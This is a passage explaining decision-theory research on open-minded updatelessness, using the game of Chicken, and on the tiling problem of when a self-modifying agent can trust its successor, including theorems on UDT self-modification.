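The agent may also have failed to think of an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but he predicts her policy perfectly and chooses his best response to it. Alice gets 3 if she dares and he swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. The payoffs are symmetric.

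If Alice would swerve on seeing her opponent dare, he dares and she gets 1. If she would dare regardless, he swerves and she gets 3. So at noon she installs a successor that always dares. She hasn't considered that her opponent might be reckless and dare whatever she does.

| Alice's policy | Ordinary predictor | Reckless predictor | Average if 30% are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 3 | −10 | −0.9 |
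| Swerve if the predictor dares | 1 | 1 | 1 |

That afternoon, her opponent dares. An ordinary predictor would have swerved, so the successor has met something Alice left out of her prior. If the successor sticks to its policy, it crashes, whereas an agent that updated and chose its best response would swerve and get 1.

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should ask what prior it *should* have had at the start, then follow the best policy under that prior. If Alice's successor decides she should have given reckless predictors a probability of 30%, it swerves. If it settles on 10%, always daring was still the better policy, with an average of 1.7, so it dares and crashes, which shows that open-minded updatelessness differs from ordinary updating.

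The drawback is that other agents can exploit it. An ordinary predictor may realise that daring will make the successor think of reckless predictors and swerve, so he dares, and Alice gets 1 instead of 3. The essay accepts this because, under the revised prior, a policy of swerving is worth 1 and keeping the old policy is worth −0.9. It also describes a version that refuses to revise its plan whenever revising would let others exploit it, but says that this version overvalues avoiding exploitation.

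The proposal doesn't specify how to set the revised prior. The successor also may not stay open-minded, because it could have a reason to rewrite itself again. For example, other agents might find a fixed policy easier to predict, which may make fixing its policy a more effective commitment. The successor might also expect to acquire beliefs that it doesn't now endorse.

### Trusting the successor

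Even a well-defined successor might contain a mistake. Suppose a TDT agent expects one mugging. A working successor would gain it $4,950, and a faulty one would cost it $1,000,000, so the rewrite is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below about 0.5%. The agent also needs some assurance that the successor won't later edit itself into something worse.

Researchers call this the tiling problem, after the way tiles repeat across a floor. Demski describes it as working out when one agent, the predecessor, will choose to modify another, the successor. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it never wants its later self to lose it. TDT doesn't tile in counterfactual mugging, because before the toss the agent wants to change how its later self will choose. *Seeking Collaborators* describes tiling as a severe requirement that eliminates many decision theories that would otherwise look good.

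In early work, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard. To trust a successor that reasons in the same way, such an agent would want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem is an obstacle because a formal system that could prove this about itself for every statement would prove every statement, including false ones. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* gives tiling results for such agents.

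Demski, Hsia and Rapoport begin with UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the payoff depends only on the agent's *effective policy*, meaning what it does once all its edits have taken effect. This excludes problems that reward or punish the code itself. Their first theorem is that, under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

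The proof starts with any policy that includes an edit, such as "at noon, change my code so that I pay at 1:00". The policy "pay at 1:00" leads to the same behaviour without the edit, so by assumption it has the same value. UDT 1.1 can choose that policy, but a TDT agent can't, because without the edit its later self would refuse to pay.

The authors find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes only one big choice and never has to trust its later choices. A realistic agent can't work out its response to every possible observation in advance. The authors want a result that meets what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which requires a tiling theorem to allow for successors whose actions the predecessor can't predict.

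UDT 1.0, Dai's original algorithm, is more suitable because it chooses its response to each observation separately. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as with the two numbered rooms, and it may get less than it could have. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, then forgets which it pressed and chooses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, it expects $4 from red and only $2 from green, so it presses red. An agent that foresaw this would want to become UDT 1.1.

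The second theorem rules out such traps by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Together with the fairness assumption, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper admits that the agent then trusts itself mainly because its choices are assumed to fit together.

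Their third theorem gives the agent a better reason. It needs five assumptions:

- Each edit changes exactly one response, which can't be the edit itself or lead to another edit.
- Making an edit is worth the same as only pretending to make it, given that the agent would respond in the edited way anyway.
- When the agent expects to choose the best later response, it expects at least the value of the best combination of present and later responses.
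- The agent is certain that the later response it would choose on its own is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will produce.

Under these assumptions, an edit can't be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later response. The agent expects its unedited later self to choose the response in that combination, so it gains nothing by editing itself to force that response. It can reach this conclusion without knowing what its later self will do.

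The third assumption is very strong. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The paper also calls the restriction on edits severe and presents all its proofs as sketches. In addition, an agent with no strict preference for an edit may still be indifferent to it, and the theorems don't rule out that an indifferent agent would make the edit.

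The theorems also don't cover agents that are still working out the mathematics, such as one that hasn't calculated a particular digit of pi. Such an agent gains new beliefs by thinking as well as by observing, so its policy has to specify what to do for each complete set of beliefs it might reach. A logical inductor can't assign probabilities to all these sets in advance, because describing its later beliefs takes statements much longer than any it currently considers. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that extends the inductor's beliefs to these longer statements. They conjecture that, with some further conditions, it will allow a more realistic tiling theorem.

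Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated edits as a separate class of actions that always succeed. In the follow-up, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent assigns a probability to that happening.

The online note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the chess-move assumption. It argues that if the agent can misjudge the value of its best later choice by up to some amount, an edit can look better than leaving the code alone by at most that amount. It also claims that the average error shrinks towards zero for an agent that learns over many rounds, given further assumptions about how the agent learns and how its choices are related. But the average error can be small even if the agent occasionally makes a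 large one, and a single bad edit could be permanent.

Similar questions arise for systems built on language models. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says it is still an open question whether such systems would keep their goals and constraints as they revise their own methods of improvement over many rounds.

All three theorems in *Understanding Trust* start with an agent that is already updateless. They give a TDT agent some reason to expect that its updateless successor won't rewrite itself, but they don't show that the TDT agent should install that successor. The agent has to judge that by its own theory, using whatever it has learned by noon. Demski's more recent plans are closer to this situation. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile page at the research mentoring programme MATS, he wants to model trust between agents that do update,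 using one logical inductor for human intellectual progress and another for AI progress, and to ask when one should trust the other.
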